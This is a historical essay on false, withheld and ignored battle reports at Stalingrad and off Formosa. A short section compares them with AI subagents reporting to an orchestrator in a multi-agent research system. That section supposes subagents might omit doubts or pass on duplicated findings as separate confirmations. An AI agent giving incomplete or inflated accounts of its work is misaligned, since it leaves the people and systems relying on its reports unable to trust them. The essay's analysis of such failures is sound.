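# False battle reports in German and Japanese command, and whether AI agents would misreport in the same way

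## How reports travel up a chain of command, and how they go wrong

In November 1942 Hermann Göring, commander-in-chief of the German air force (the Luftwaffe), promised Hitler that aircraft could keep the Sixth Army supplied after Soviet forces had encircled it at Stalingrad. The air commanders who would have to fly in the supplies had already called this impossible. In October 1944 Japan announced that its airmen had sunk eleven American aircraft carriers off Formosa (now Taiwan), when they had sunk none. History of War's *Battle off Formosa, 12-16 October 1944* gives the figure of eleven for the announcement of 16 October.

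An upward report is what a subordinate tells a superior about results, capacity or losses. It can go wrong at several points between the cockpit and the high command, and at some of them this can happen without anyone being afraid or dishonest. The usual explanation for failures like these two is that subordinates were afraid to report bad news, and fear may well be part of it. In some AI systems, one program assigns parts of a task to others and acts on what they report back. It is not obvious whether those reports fail in the same ways or for the same reasons.

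### Who reported to whom

At Stalingrad the army and the air force had separate chains of command, both leading to Hitler. Friedrich Paulus, who commanded the Sixth Army, answered to Maximilian von Weichs at Army Group B. Above Weichs was the army's headquarters in East Prussia, where Kurt Zeitzler was chief of the Army General Staff. In the air force, Martin Fiebig led Fliegerkorps VIII, the air corps for the Stalingrad sector. He answered to Wolfram von Richthofen, whose air fleet, Luftflotte 4, covered all of southern Russia. Above Richthofen were Hans Jeschonnek, chief of the Luftwaffe General Staff, and then Göring. An air general could tell an army general that the army's plans were madness, but he could not give him an order. Hitler's distance from the front made this worse. Hayward (1997) finds in *Stalingrad* that Hitler spent the days of the decision at his mountain house in Bavaria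 and then on a train, without contact with any of the army or air commanders at the front. With him were his military advisers, Wilhelm Keitel and Alfred Jodl, who had no detailed figures of their own.

The Japanese chains of command were less unified at the top. Most of the supposed victory off Formosa rested on the claims of the T Attack Force, a torpedo force for night and bad-weather attacks under Captain Shuzo Kuno. It belonged to Admiral Fukudome's Second Air Fleet, which came under the Combined Fleet, the navy's main operational command, led by Admiral Toyoda. Above that, in Tokyo, was Imperial General Headquarters, the wartime high command. The Naval General Staff formed its navy section and the Army General Staff its army section. The emperor was supreme commander of both services. United States Army Japan's *Japanese Monograph No. 45*, which former Japanese officers drafted after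 the war and partly from memory, describes the two chiefs of staff as separately responsible to the throne. When the services had to act together, the chiefs worked out a "Central Agreement", but the great majority of orders came from one service alone. Army field commanders could reach the emperor only through their own chief of staff, and the emperor did not openly make decisions. So in practice no officer was in charge of both services, and army planners depended on the navy to tell them what it had sunk.

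### From the cockpit to the high command

In an air attack on ships, a crew sees something (observation) and, back at base, says what it achieved. That statement is a claim, meaning a result reported by those who took part before anyone has checked it. An officer questions the crew (interrogation). A staff adds up or summarises the claims of many crews (aggregation) and sends the total to the next headquarters (forwarding), where someone acts on it or sets it aside (decision). Aggregation and forwarding repeat at each level. A claim becomes a confirmed result only when evidence independent of the crew establishes it, and nothing in this sequence ensures that such evidence arrives before the decision is made.

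A report on capacity, such as how many tons an air fleet can lift in a day, moves up the chain in much the same way, but it starts with a staff calculation instead of a crew's claim.

Fukudome described most of these steps in a U.S. Naval Institute article (1952). His account of his own doubts deserves caution, because he had been formally responsible for the Formosa report and had some reason to present himself as a doubter. But his description of the reporting routine is specific and does not flatter his own command.

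The errors began with what the crews could see. About half of the T Attack Force came from the army, whose flyers had trained over the sea for two to six months. The usual estimate at the time was that a beginner needed at least three years before he could attack ships at night. Fukudome wrote that virtually none of the army flyers could tell one type of ship from another, and he judged the navy's own men not much better. In the dark, a crew could mistake the flame of an American gun for a direct hit. Crews also exaggerated the types of ship they saw, reporting destroyers as cruisers, cruisers as battleships, and sometimes battleships as carriers. Because these errors ran in one direction, they did not cancel out when a staff further up added the reports together.

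Fukudome thought the reports ran high partly because airmen wanted fame. Commander Moriyoshi Yamaguchi thought so too. In the record of his postwar questioning, WW2DB's *Interrogation Nav 44, Commander Moriyoshi Yamaguchi*, he says of the crews' reports that "they like to boost it up", though he adds that he saw none of the attacks himself. Overclaiming means reporting more enemy losses than occurred, whether by error or by intent, and the size of an inflated total does not show how much of the excess was deliberate.

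Commanders questioned every returning airman closely, which should have caught some of these errors, but they had little to check the answers against. Fukudome admitted that he had no concrete ground for rejecting a claim unless he could clearly establish a duplication or an error. The questioning also reached only the crews that came back. By Fukudome's figures, the Japanese flew 761 sorties against the carrier forces and lost 179 aircraft, nearly one for every four sorties. What the lost crews had seen, including attacks that failed, was missing from the record. This is an example of selection, in which the people who remain to report, or the facts that a staff chooses to pass on, are not a fair sample of what happened.

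The staff then added up the crews' reports. If five crews attack one cruiser at night and each reports a hit on a carrier, each crew has mistaken only the type of ship, but the total comes to five carriers. Fukudome believed that something like this had happened, with crew after crew attacking the same target and the staff counting it as several ships.

Staffs knew that claims were generally inflated, so they discounted them, cutting each by a fixed fraction. Fukudome wrote that he saw at once that Kuno's report was exaggerated and, going by his own statistics, took about a third of it to be true. In fact, less than a tenth was. A fixed discount is based on the error rate of earlier battles, so it fails when the new crews are worse or the night is darker. The more serious weakness in a case like Formosa, it seems to me, is that a discount can't reduce a positive claim to zero, which was the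 correct number of carriers sunk.

The way a report was forwarded determined which recipients benefited from any doubts about it. Kuno was the senior commander in Kyushu, in southern Japan, while Fukudome was in Formosa. Kuno radioed his results to Fukudome, the Combined Fleet and Imperial General Headquarters at the same time, so Fukudome's discount applied to only one of the three copies.

Each headquarters that forwards a report can also leave things out or shade them. On 22 November 1942 Paulus told the army group above him that he meant to hold his ground if he could close his southern front and receive ample supplies by air. Fiebig had warned Paulus's headquarters twice by telephone that air supply was not feasible, and Hayward points out that Paulus ignored the airmen's arguments in his message. Jodl shaded his advice to please Hitler, who had treated him roughly after a disagreement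 in September. In November Jodl gave advice that was cautious in tone but still agreed with what Hitler wanted to do.

At the last step, a superior can believe a false report or reject a true one. Toyoda accepted the Formosa claims and on 15 October ordered his whole fleet to pursue the Americans. Vice Admiral Kiyohide Shima, who led the cruisers and destroyers that sailed from Japan, had the same claims. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Battle of Leyte Gulf in Detail*, he soon concluded that the claims were wildly inflated and turned back.

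### False, withheld and ignored

Accounts of bad reporting often fail to distinguish among false reports, true reports that someone withholds, and true reports that the recipient ignores, all of which occurred at Stalingrad.

Göring's assurance was a false report, which he gave before studying detailed data or consulting experts on air supply. But people can make false reports without lying. Jeschonnek had told Hitler much the same thing on 20 November, when both men expected the encirclement to be short, and he tried to take it back once his staff had checked the figures.

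The withheld report concerned supply containers. Jeschonnek's calculations relied on standard containers known as the "250 kg" and the "1,000 kg", named after the bombs they replaced on the aircraft's racks. They held only about two-thirds of those weights. A supply officer told Jeschonnek, who told Göring and asked him to warn Hitler. Göring forbade Jeschonnek to tell Hitler and repeated his own promise. The correct information therefore stopped one step short of Hitler. The evidence is late, because Hayward relies on the diary of Göring's deputy, Erhard Milch, who learned of the episode only in 1946.

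Ignored reports were the most common. Richthofen spent 21 November telephoning almost every relevant commander, including Göring, to say that he lacked the aircraft for an airlift. The next day Weichs told the high command that an airlift could bring in only a tenth of the army's essential daily needs, even in good weather. Zeitzler put the front commanders' view to Hitler, who called him too pessimistic. Richthofen wrote in his diary on 25 November that Hitler "heard everything we had to say" and decided against it. Ignoring a report and weakening it are not fully distinct here, because nobody would put Richthofen's calls through to Hitler, who heard the warnings second-hand from an officer whose judgement he already distrusted.

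These failures need different remedies. An independent check on the figures can expose a false report, and a second channel to the top can carry what one officer holds back. Neither helps much when a leader has the correct figure but prefers another. Fear can explain why a subordinate lies or keeps quiet, but it cannot explain why a leader disregards a warning he has received.

### Reports between AI agents

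An agent is an AI system, usually built on a large language model, that carries out a task in several steps with tools such as web search. An orchestrator is an agent that divides a task among subagents, which each do one part and report back. An instance is one running copy of a model. Many instances can share the same weights, the learned numbers that determine how the model responds, so the subagents in a group may all be copies of the same model.

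*How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a system of this kind built by Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. An orchestrator typically starts three to five subagents in parallel. Each subagent searches within its own context window (the text that a model can take into account at one time) and condenses what it finds. The orchestrator then decides from those findings whether to search further. It is spared reading everything its subagents have read, so it depends on their reports. If a subagent omits a doubt, the orchestrator may have no sign that the doubt existed.

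Some of the problems that Anthropic lists resemble those in a military chain of command. Vague instructions led subagents to repeat one another's searches, and an orchestrator that receives the same finding twice could mistake it for two independent confirmations. The engineers also warn of a "game of telephone", in which information gets lost as it passes through several stages. They suggest that subagents save their full work outside the conversation and give the orchestrator a short reference to it. This keeps the original evidence available, but it helps only if the orchestrator or a person checks that evidence.

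## The promise to supply Stalingrad by air, November 1942

Göring's chief of staff, Hans Jeschonnek, told Hitler that the Luftwaffe could supply the Sixth Army by air. Two days later Göring gave Hitler his own firm assurance, and historians usually blame him for the promise. Jeschonnek was thinking of a short emergency, but within four days Hitler had turned Jeschonnek's estimate into a plan to feed about 250,000 men, through the winter if necessary. Hayward reconstructs these days from diaries, teletype messages and postwar testimony, and some of that evidence is much weaker than the rest.

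### Jeschonnek's estimate and Hitler's first order

Soviet forces broke through north-west of Stalingrad on 19 November and south of the city the next day. On 20 November Hitler put Field Marshal Erich von Manstein in charge of Army Group Don, a new command meant to restore the front. Hitler also called Jeschonnek to his mountain house that day. Göring was chairing an oil conference and did not come. No verbatim record of the meeting has surfaced, and Hayward's sources for it include postwar statements by Jeschonnek's secretary and his adjutant.

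Hitler told Jeschonnek that the Soviets would probably cut off the Sixth Army within days and that Manstein would attack to free it as soon as he could. Jeschonnek answered that the Luftwaffe could fly in enough supplies if it used bombers as well as transport aircraft and had adequate airfields inside and outside the pocket. He reminded Hitler that the Luftwaffe had kept 100,000 encircled men alive for several months the previous winter at Demyansk, in northern Russia. Jeschonnek had made no detailed calculation and had not consulted transport specialists or Richthofen, whose air fleet would have to fly the supplies in.

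On the afternoon of 21 November Hitler ordered Paulus to stand firm despite the danger of "temporary encirclement" and to keep the railway open as long as possible. He said only that orders about an airlift would follow. He had publicly committed himself to holding Stalingrad, assuring the German people in September that nobody would drive their soldiers out and boasting of the city's capture in a Munich speech two weeks before the Soviet attack.

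Hitler and Jeschonnek intended the airlift as a stopgap until Manstein arrived, but Paulus's senior officers in the Sixth Army expected to depend on the air force for weeks or months unless they broke out at once. They asked for 750 tons of supplies a day, a figure that horrified the local air commanders.

Göring probably first discussed the airlift with Hitler by telephone that same day. Hayward takes this from David Irving, a British writer who had reconstructed Göring's movements. Three years after Hayward's article appeared, a London judge found that Irving had deliberately misrepresented historical evidence in other works, so claims that rest on Irving alone call for caution. In this account, Göring named no tonnage. He said the army should stand fast and the Luftwaffe would do all in its power. He then told his quartermasters to mobilise every available transport aircraft.

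### Göring's promise and the supply containers

On 22 November Göring went to see Hitler, who asked whether he still supported the airlift. "Ja, it can be done," Göring replied. He later gave two explanations. He told his friend Bruno Lörzer, a Luftwaffe general, that Hitler had said the Sixth Army was lost if the air force could not supply it, and that he had to agree because he and the air force would have been blamed if he refused. He told Paul Körner, a senior official, that Jeschonnek's papers had reached Hitler before Göring had seen them, and that all he could do was offer his services if the figures were right.

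These excuses are hard to reconcile. Lörzer recalled Göring saying that he had given way under pressure, while Körner recalled him saying that he had relied on his staff's calculations. Both accounts are also secondhand, and come from interviews given roughly a decade after Göring's death, Lörzer's in 1956 and Körner's in 1955.

Within hours, Göring learned that the supply containers held only about two-thirds of the assumed weight. He forbade Jeschonnek to tell Hitler because he thought it was too late. Every 300 tons planned for delivery in these containers would come to only about 200 tons, and the Luftwaffe would need about 50 percent more flights to make up the difference.

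When Göring telephoned Hitler to repeat his promise, he suggested that Hitler call Göring's own deputy, Milch, if he was still unsure. By Hayward's account, Milch did not learn of the container error until 1946, so a call to him would not have exposed it. The error did not decide the airlift's outcome, because the airlift was far too small even on the uncorrected figures. It matters more as evidence of what Göring knew when he repeated his promise. After the call, Göring left for Paris in his private train and, according to Hayward, spent the next four days visiting art dealers and galleries.

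By then Richthofen had argued with Jeschonnek several times by telephone, and Jeschonnek was trying to withdraw his assurance. He told Hitler that he might have been too hasty and suggested that the Sixth Army should break out. Hitler answered that Keitel and Jodl wanted the army to stay and that Jeschonnek's superior had now guaranteed the supplies.

Hayward again relies on Irving for this retraction, and other evidence suggests it was weaker than it sounds. On 24 November Richthofen wrote in his diary, "Jeschonnek has no view at all." *Attrition on the Periphery*, a chapter of a history of the Luftwaffe, also says that Jeschonnek and his staff accepted the airlift almost without comment. According to the chapter, his silence left the army's leaders without the air staff's support when they argued for a breakout. Jeschonnek may have expressed his doubts to Hitler so mildly that nobody else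 could use them. Hayward describes him as speaking "meekly".

### How far the warnings travelled

Fiebig warned the Sixth Army itself twice by telephone. On 21 November he asked Arthur Schmidt, Paulus's chief of staff, how the army planned to supply itself once the Soviets had cut its supply line. Schmidt replied that everything would have to come by air. Fiebig told him this was impossible, especially with so many transport aircraft already in use in North Africa. Paulus was listening on another telephone and occasionally joined in. Fiebig called again at seven the next morning to say that the army was relying too heavily on aircraft and that nobody could predict the weather or the enemy.

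Later that day Wolfgang Pickert, commander of an anti-aircraft division and the senior Luftwaffe officer in the pocket, told Paulus and Schmidt the same thing in person. He wanted the army to break out to the south-west and offered his guns to cover it. Schmidt objected that Hitler had ordered the army to stay, that it lacked fuel, that the Soviets held the higher ground and that a breakout would mean abandoning 15,000 sick and wounded. When Pickert insisted that aircraft could not supply a whole army, Schmidt answered that it simply had to be done and that his men would eat their horses. Pickert's version is the only surviving account of the conversation.

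In these exchanges Schmidt argued that because Hitler had ordered the army to stay, the air force had to supply it. He did not offer a different estimate of what the aircraft could carry, so more precise figures from the airmen would not have answered his argument.

Two months later Paulus spoke as if nobody had warned him. On 19 January 1943 a bomber commander, Major Erich Thiel, flew into the pocket to inspect its last main airfield. *The Ghosts of Stalingrad* (Akins, 2004) quotes Paulus asking Thiel why the Luftwaffe had ever said it could carry out the mission. Paulus added that he would have broken out if someone had told him it was impossible. The airmen did not invent their objections after the defeat. Richthofen's diary for 21 November describes his own efforts to convince the Sixth Army that the aircraft were not available. Fiebig's written report of his telephone warnings is later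 evidence, dated 26 January, a week after Thiel's flight, when Fiebig had good reason to put them on record.

Richthofen took his warnings higher and persuaded Weichs at Army Group B. In the message that put the airlift's capacity at a tenth of the army's needs, Weichs also recommended an immediate breakout, despite the heavy losses it would cause. Hayward's text dates the message to 22 November, but his notes cite it under the 23rd. If the later date is right, it arrived only hours before Hitler's final order. Hitler respected Richthofen's judgement more than any other airman's, but he heard Richthofen's views only through Zeitzler, so Richthofen's reputation did little to help them.

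Paulus did eventually report the supply problem to Hitler, in a message sent at 9.30 p.m. on 23 November. He said that "timely and adequate supply has been ruled out", asked for freedom to decide on a breakout, and added that all five of his corps commanders agreed with him. Hitler replied at 1.40 the next morning that the Sixth Army, which he now called "Fortress Stalingrad", was to stay, and that a hundred more Junkers transports were on their way. Zeitzler recalled Hitler shouting that the garrison could if necessary hold out all winter until a spring offensive. Hitler still counted on the supplies, although he had given up the idea of a short encirclement, on which Jeschonnek had based his assurance.

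Manstein's appraisal reached the high command later that day. According to Hayward's notes, it dates from about one in the afternoon, some eleven hours after the order to Paulus, so it cannot have caused that order. Manstein agreed that a breakout was the safest course, but he thought the army could still be saved if a relief attack began in early December and the promised reinforcements came in time. If relief or adequate air supply proved impossible, he thought the army should break out. Hitler proudly told Zeitzler and his other advisers that this was much closer to his own view than the advice of his "defeatist" generals. He had again accepted the favourable part of an assessment and largely ignored its conditions. Because Manstein seemed to support Hitler, Zeitzler now had less chance of changing Hitler's mind.

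On 25 November Walther von Seydlitz, one of the corps commanders in the pocket, also warned Paulus in writing that the army must break out or face destruction within days. He was right about the airlift, but he claimed that even 1,000 tons a day would be too little, when the army's quartermaster had just reported that the army could survive on 500. Hayward thinks such careless errors made the report less persuasive. Paulus and Schmidt still forwarded it to Manstein, saying that they disagreed with many of Seydlitz's reasons but shared his conclusion.

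### Why the numbers did not add up

The figures from the Demyansk airlift showed that it was a poor precedent for Stalingrad. The 100,000 men at Demyansk had needed about 300 tons of supplies a day. The Luftwaffe committed almost 500 Junkers Ju 52s, its standard three-engined transport, because only about 150 of them could fly on a given winter day. At the same rate, the 250,000 men at Stalingrad needed 750 tons a day and a fleet of about 1,250 Ju 52s. *Lifeline from the Sky* (Brunhaver, 1996) puts the Luftwaffe's entire Ju 52 fleet at 750, and Hayward counts 250 that were carrying troops to Tunisia during these months.

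Soviet aircraft had done little to disrupt the flights to Demyansk, but at the start of the Stalingrad offensive the Soviets had three air armies in the area with 1,267 aircraft, up to a quarter of them defective, according to *The Stalingrad airlift statistics*. Akins argues that success at Demyansk, and at a smaller pocket at Kholm, had made German leaders overconfident. The Luftwaffe also had no senior transport specialist at headquarters to explain how much conditions had changed.

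The army's stated needs fell during the first days, although it had no fewer men to feed. Its demand for 750 tons soon became 500, which Brunhaver describes as a compromise between Göring and Zeitzler. Hayward lists the quartermaster's figure of 500 as 300 cubic metres of fuel plus 200 tons of ammunition, which adds a volume to a weight and includes no food. Zeitzler's minimum was an average of 300 tons a day, after allowing for the army's stocks and every possible emergency measure. Because bad weather would stop flights on some days, he reckoned that the Luftwaffe would have to carry 500 tons on each day it could fly, but the high command ordered 300.

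The following table shows what each demand would have required, assuming two tons per flight, one flight a day for each serviceable aircraft, and 35 per cent of the fleet fit to fly. The 35 per cent figure is the midpoint of the 30 to 40 per cent range in *Facts of the Stalingrad airlift*. The last column compares each demand with the Luftwaffe's average delivery of 116 tons a day.

| Daily demand | Flights needed | Ju 52s needed | Share of demand delivered |
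|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 300 tons | 150 | about 430 | 39% |
| 500 tons | 250 | about 710 | 23% |
| 750 tons | 375 | about 1,070 | 15% |

These figures are optimistic because they assume that aircraft could fly every day. *Facts of the Stalingrad airlift* allows for bad weather and concludes that Richthofen needed at least 800 Ju 52s to meet even the minimum of 300 tons. Brunhaver's text gives the Luftwaffe staff's estimate as 10,050 aircraft, almost certainly a misprint for 1,050. At 35 per cent readiness and two tons a flight, 1,050 aircraft would have lifted 735 tons.

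The plan was unworkable even on a more generous estimate of the load. Akins estimates that a Ju 52 could carry two and a half tons and a Heinkel He 111, a bomber that the Luftwaffe also used as a transport, could carry two. He calculates that delivering 600 to 750 tons a day would still have required 240 to 300 flights, or a landing every five or six minutes around the clock. Only one airfield in the pocket, Pitomnik, could handle aircraft at night.

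The Luftwaffe's staff thought an airlift could deliver at most 350 tons a day. Brunhaver writes that Göring demanded 500 at a conference on 23 November, although Jeschonnek had given the lower figure. In Hayward's chronology Göring had already left for Paris, so either the date is wrong or he was not at the conference. *Attrition on the Periphery* also gives 350 tons as the limit, and only in the best circumstances. To reach it, the Luftwaffe would have had to strip its training units of aircraft. The army needed an average of 300 tons a day, including days when nothing could fly, but the fleet might carry 350 only on a good day. The 350 figure may help to explain why an airlift looked feasible to some people at headquarters, since it was higher than the army's average need.

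The shortfall was visible almost at once. On 25 November Richthofen recorded that he had 30 Ju 52s available, that nine had flown into the pocket, and that the day's total was 75 tons. He reported this to Göring. The transport fleet reached 200 aircraft on 2 December and 300 on 8 December, but usually only 30 to 40 per cent could fly, and in the worst weather only 10 to 20 per cent. The best day was 7 December, with about 362 tons, and on some days nothing arrived. *Attrition on the Periphery* counts only three days above 300 tons, all in December, and puts most days at around 100 tons.

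The Luftwaffe delivered 8,350.7 tons between 24 November and 3 February, according to *The Stalingrad airlift statistics*, which gives an average of 117.6 tons a day. That average is correct for 71 days. Counting both the first and last days makes the period 72 days and the average 116.0, which matches the 116 in Forsyth's *The Stalingrad Airlift* (2022). Brunhaver gives a slightly lower total of 8,250.2 tons, or 114.6 a day. All of these averages are below 40 per cent of the minimum. For the 250,000 men in the pocket at the start, 116 tons a day was less than half a kilogram each, including food, fuel and ammunition. The Luftwaffe lost 488 aircraft delivering these supplies.

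### Zeitzler's daily figures

Zeitzler tried once to hold Göring to his promise. *A dramatic decision* reproduces his account of the scene from the 1956 book *The Fatal Decisions*. Zeitzler had given up arguing strategy with Hitler and instead brought him tables of the army's supply needs, because he knew statistics impressed Hitler. Hitler sent for Göring, who assured him that the Luftwaffe could supply the army. Zeitzler then asked Göring how many tons it would have to fly in each day. Göring did not know, but when Zeitzler told him, he said he could do it. Zeitzler called this a lie. Hitler ended the argument by saying that he had no choice but to believe Göring's report.

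Zeitzler then asked for permission to give Hitler a daily report of the tonnage flown in during the previous 24 hours. Göring objected that this was none of Zeitzler's business, but Hitler agreed.

The date of this quarrel affects what it can prove. *A dramatic decision* places it on the night of 23 November, after a first argument the previous night at Hitler's headquarters in East Prussia. If Hayward's chronology is right, the first argument cannot have happened there on the 22nd, because Hitler arrived in East Prussia only late on the 23rd. Zeitzler himself could say only that the quarrel took place between 22 and 26 November. Hayward puts it just outside that range, on about the 27th, when Göring returned from Paris.

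Hayward's dating of the quarrel relies on Irving for the days Göring left and returned. Richthofen's diary supports the central fact, since he complained on 25 November that Göring was in Paris, but it does not show when Göring had left. A quarrel in the early hours of the 24th is therefore unlikely, though the diary alone does not exclude it. If Hayward is right, the quarrel came too late to influence the decision, although many writers have treated it as the last chance to prevent the airlift. On Hayward's dating, the airlift had already been running for three days, so Hitler did not have to rely on competing forecasts alone and could have asked how much had arrived.

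Zeitzler's request was sensible because it gave Hitler figures that did not have to pass through Göring. According to Zeitzler, several Luftwaffe officers had put their doubts in writing and Göring had locked the papers away. Zeitzler was Göring's enemy and wrote after Göring's death, but Richthofen suspected something similar at the time. On 18 December Richthofen wrote in his diary that he had proof that people had twisted his words before passing them on, and that he now sent only teletype messages. In another passage, which Forsyth quotes, he complained that either his reports had gone no further or nobody had taken them seriously, and he could not tell which.

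There is little sign that the daily figures changed anything. Zeitzler wrote that he had gained only Göring's enmity, and he later offered to resign, but Hitler refused. Deliveries stayed far below the minimum through December while Hitler kept the army where it was. Around 20 December a German relief force came within about 30 to 35 miles of the pocket. Manstein urged Hitler to allow a breakout, but Hitler would not decide, and Paulus would not act without his approval. By then, Brunhaver writes, the Sixth Army had only enough fuel for its tanks to advance 18 miles. In mid-January, after appeals from the Sixth Army, Hitler sent Milch to take over the airlift and improve it, but this did not free the army.

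Daily delivery figures were most useful while there was still time to act on them. Because deliveries fell short, the army was using up the fuel it needed for a breakout, so each day of waiting made a breakout harder. The early totals were easy to explain away because the transport fleet was still assembling. Then on 7 December a single day's deliveries exceeded the target, which could have encouraged anyone who wanted to believe the airlift would succeed.

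### Did Göring deceive Hitler?

Manstein wrote in his memoirs that Göring was responsible, whether he had misjudged his air force or craved admiration. Many later writers have agreed, and *Attrition on the Periphery* still calls Göring "the main culprit". Much of Göring's behaviour supports this view. He made the promise without studying the figures, concealed an error when he learned of it, and left for Paris when he should have been organising the airlift. But Manstein's own appraisal had strengthened Hitler's resolve to keep the army at Stalingrad, so Manstein had a reason to blame someone else.

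Hayward argues that Hitler had already decided when Göring arrived, and HistoryNet also says the plan was in motion by then. The strongest evidence is an entry in Richthofen's diary for 11 February 1943, less than two weeks after Paulus's surrender. Hitler told Richthofen that Göring was not entirely to blame, because Hitler himself had promised the Sixth Army supplies by air without Göring's knowledge. The entry is better evidence than the postwar recollections because Richthofen wrote it at the time and Hitler was admitting his own fault, though he may also have wanted to protect Göring.

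Hitler's treatment of Jeschonnek also suggests that he was not trying to find out what the air force could carry. He believed Jeschonnek on 20 November, before Jeschonnek had calculated anything, and dismissed him when he came back with checked figures. If Hitler had wanted to know, he would have trusted the checked figures over the first assurance, or telephoned Richthofen. This argument is only as strong as the evidence that Jeschonnek retracted his assurance, which comes through Irving.

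Göring's promise still made some difference. The order of 21 November had left open whether there would be an airlift, and *Attrition on the Periphery* describes Hitler as vacillating for several days before he decided on the 24th. When Jeschonnek and Zeitzler objected, Hitler cited Göring's assurance. If Göring had refused on 22 November, Hitler would have had to overrule the head of his air force as well as the army's chief of staff. He might have done so, given how firmly he had committed himself to the city, but he could not have told Zeitzler that he was relying on expert advice. Hayward holds Hitler and Göring equally responsible and gives Jeschonnek a smaller share.

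Whether Göring knowingly lied is harder to establish. Hermann Plocher, a Luftwaffe general who later wrote a history of the air war in Russia, thought Göring might sincerely have believed he could supply Stalingrad by air. Hayward rejects this because of what Göring told Lörzer, his silence about the containers and his trip to Paris. But the remark to Lörzer is second-hand, and Göring might also have gone to Paris because he was carelessly confident. His silence about the containers is the best evidence of deceit, but that story rests on a late diary entry by Milch, who despised him. If the story is true, Göring was deceiving Hitler when he telephoned to repeat his promise, though he may not have known whether he could keep it when he first made it.

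## The victory off Formosa that did not happen, October 1944

In October 1944 an American carrier fleet, Task Force 38, raided Japanese airfields from Okinawa to Luzon to weaken Japan's air power before the landing on Leyte in the Philippines. It struck Okinawa on 10 October and Formosa on the 12th. Japanese aircraft attacked the fleet over the next five days but sank none of its ships.

The Japanese navy knew this enemy fairly well. Yamada (2006), in *昭和天皇と軍事情報* ("The Shōwa Emperor and Military Information"), compares what the navy reported to the emperor with American records. He quotes an intelligence telegram of 11 October that listed sixteen carriers in the task force, eight large and eight light, when there were seventeen. The navy had worked this out partly by questioning captured American airmen. It did not know where the carriers were, because it lacked the aircraft to search properly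 and expected no invasion of the Philippines before mid-December. The estimate of sixteen later limited how many carriers Japan could believably claim to have hit.

### The T Attack Force and the night of 12 October

The T in T Attack Force stood for typhoon. The navy formed the force in March 1944 because its planners thought American airmen would be at a disadvantage in darkness and storms. The army contributed two squadrons of about thirty bombers each. In his U.S. Naval Institute article, Fukudome traced the idea to rough-sea exercises he had helped promote in the 1930s, one of which ran into a real typhoon and ended with many damaged ships. He wrote that he relied on the T Attack Force more than on any other unit, although he knew how inexperienced its crews were. When he inspected the force, he asked each airman whether he had ever seen a submarine, and many had not.

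Even an experienced officer could misread an air battle in good light. On the morning of 12 October, Fukudome watched from his command post in southern Formosa as his fighters dived on the American formation. When aircraft began to fall in flames, he clapped and shouted "Well done! Well done! A tremendous success!" Then he looked more closely and saw that all the falling aircraft were Japanese.

The T Attack Force went out that evening. *The Battle for Leyte Gulf, October 1944* (Bates, 1953), a U.S. Naval War College study that draws on Japanese unit records, counts 101 aircraft in the attack. Sixty-seven carried torpedoes, ten carried bombs, and the other twenty-four were there to find targets and direct the attack. The aircraft reached the American ships at about seven o'clock in small groups, partly because bad weather had separated them, and some found no target. Fukudome's headquarters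 received reports claiming that ten ships were on fire and that four of these had sunk. His staff presumed that the four were carriers. According to American action reports, the attack damaged no ship in the task force.

In Yamada's account, the columns of flame the crews saw at sea were real, but they came from Japanese aircraft that American guns had shot down. Forty-two of the aircraft that flew that night, including five sent ahead to search, never reached their destination airfields on Formosa. The Americans claimed to have shot down only twelve, but twelve burning wrecks would be enough to account for the ten burning ships reported, even without gun flashes or two crews reporting the same fire. Heavier losses could therefore produce larger claims, because every aircraft that crashed near the fleet gave the surviving crews another fire to report.

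Fukudome, writing from memory, instead said that the 101 aircraft attacked in daylight on the 12th and that the T Attack Force made its first night attack on the 13th. He was probably mistaken, because Bates uses reports that the units wrote at the time, and Captain Kuno, who commanded the force, claimed sinkings for the 12th.

Major Eizo Hori, an army staff officer from Imperial General Headquarters, was at the Kanoya air base in southern Kyushu on the afternoon of 13 October. According to his memoir, which Yamada quotes, airmen were reporting to a senior officer there. One crew claimed a ship of the "Arizona" type and another claimed the carrier Enterprise. The officer congratulated each of them, and someone wrote the result on a large blackboard. Telegrams arrived with more sinkings, and the men cheered each time the list grew. Hori wondered who had confirmed any of this. He questioned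 some of the airmen, became convinced that the claims were inflated and reported this to Tokyo. The memoir appeared in 1989, so its dialogue is hardly exact, but it agrees with what a naval airman named Seko remembered of Okinawa. When Seko's torpedo unit landed there on the 14th, the ground crews had already heard that nine to fourteen carriers had been sunk, and they told the newcomers that there was nothing left for them to sink.

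### From two ships to thirteen carriers

The first report reached Tokyo at 4.05 a.m. on 13 October, in a telegram from the air base at Takao, on Formosa. It claimed only moderate damage to two ships of unknown type, one of them probably a carrier. Later that day the Naval General Staff told the emperor that two ships had almost certainly sunk and two more had suffered moderate damage. It could not identify any of the four, but thought that one of each pair was probably a carrier. It added that 45 aircraft from Okinawa "should have" attacked during the night, and that the results were still unknown.

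Fukudome's headquarters counted four ships sunk. The Naval General Staff, the headquarters furthest from the battle, was the most cautious at this point, and Bates records that it had cut the claims to two sunk and two damaged. But by the end of the 13th, after a second attack by the T Attack Force, the Combined Fleet's chief of staff estimated "more than six ships sunk or afire".

At 2 p.m. on 14 October, Tokyo received a combat summary from the T Attack Force that listed ten ships of unknown type as confirmed on fire. Kuno's own telegram arrived at 5.48 p.m. He claimed that his men had sunk six to eight carriers on the 12th, including three or four large fleet carriers, and another three to five on the 13th, including two or three fleet carriers. He also claimed that they had sunk or damaged a considerable number of other ships on both days.

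The reported result for the night of 12 October had gone from four ships sunk, to two, to six or eight carriers. Nothing Yamada quotes from the telegrams explains the last step. The first claims to reach Formosa had also included ten fires, so the ten unidentified ships in the afternoon summary may well be the same ones. If so, somebody at Kanoya decided between two o'clock and a quarter to six that most of the fires had been burning carriers and that those carriers had sunk.

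The Japanese claims for the 13th had some factual basis. That evening the T Attack Force crippled the cruiser Canberra with a torpedo, and the carrier Franklin suffered slight damage. Kuno reported the loss of three to five carriers.

### A review that only repeated the claim

Officers in Tokyo received many of the units' messages directly, but they waited for the Combined Fleet's own judgement instead of simply accepting Kuno's telegram. The judgement came at 12.55 a.m. on 15 October, about seven hours after Kuno's message. *台湾沖航空戦並ニ関連電報綴*, a note by Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies (NIDS) on the surviving file of telegrams, shows the two messages side by side and finds that they list identical results.

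Tokyo gave the second telegram much more weight than the first. According to Yamada, the high command assumed that the Combined Fleet had examined the evidence before endorsing the figures, and the mood in Tokyo turned to certainty. In effect, the staff there had mistaken a repetition of the same claim for confirmation.

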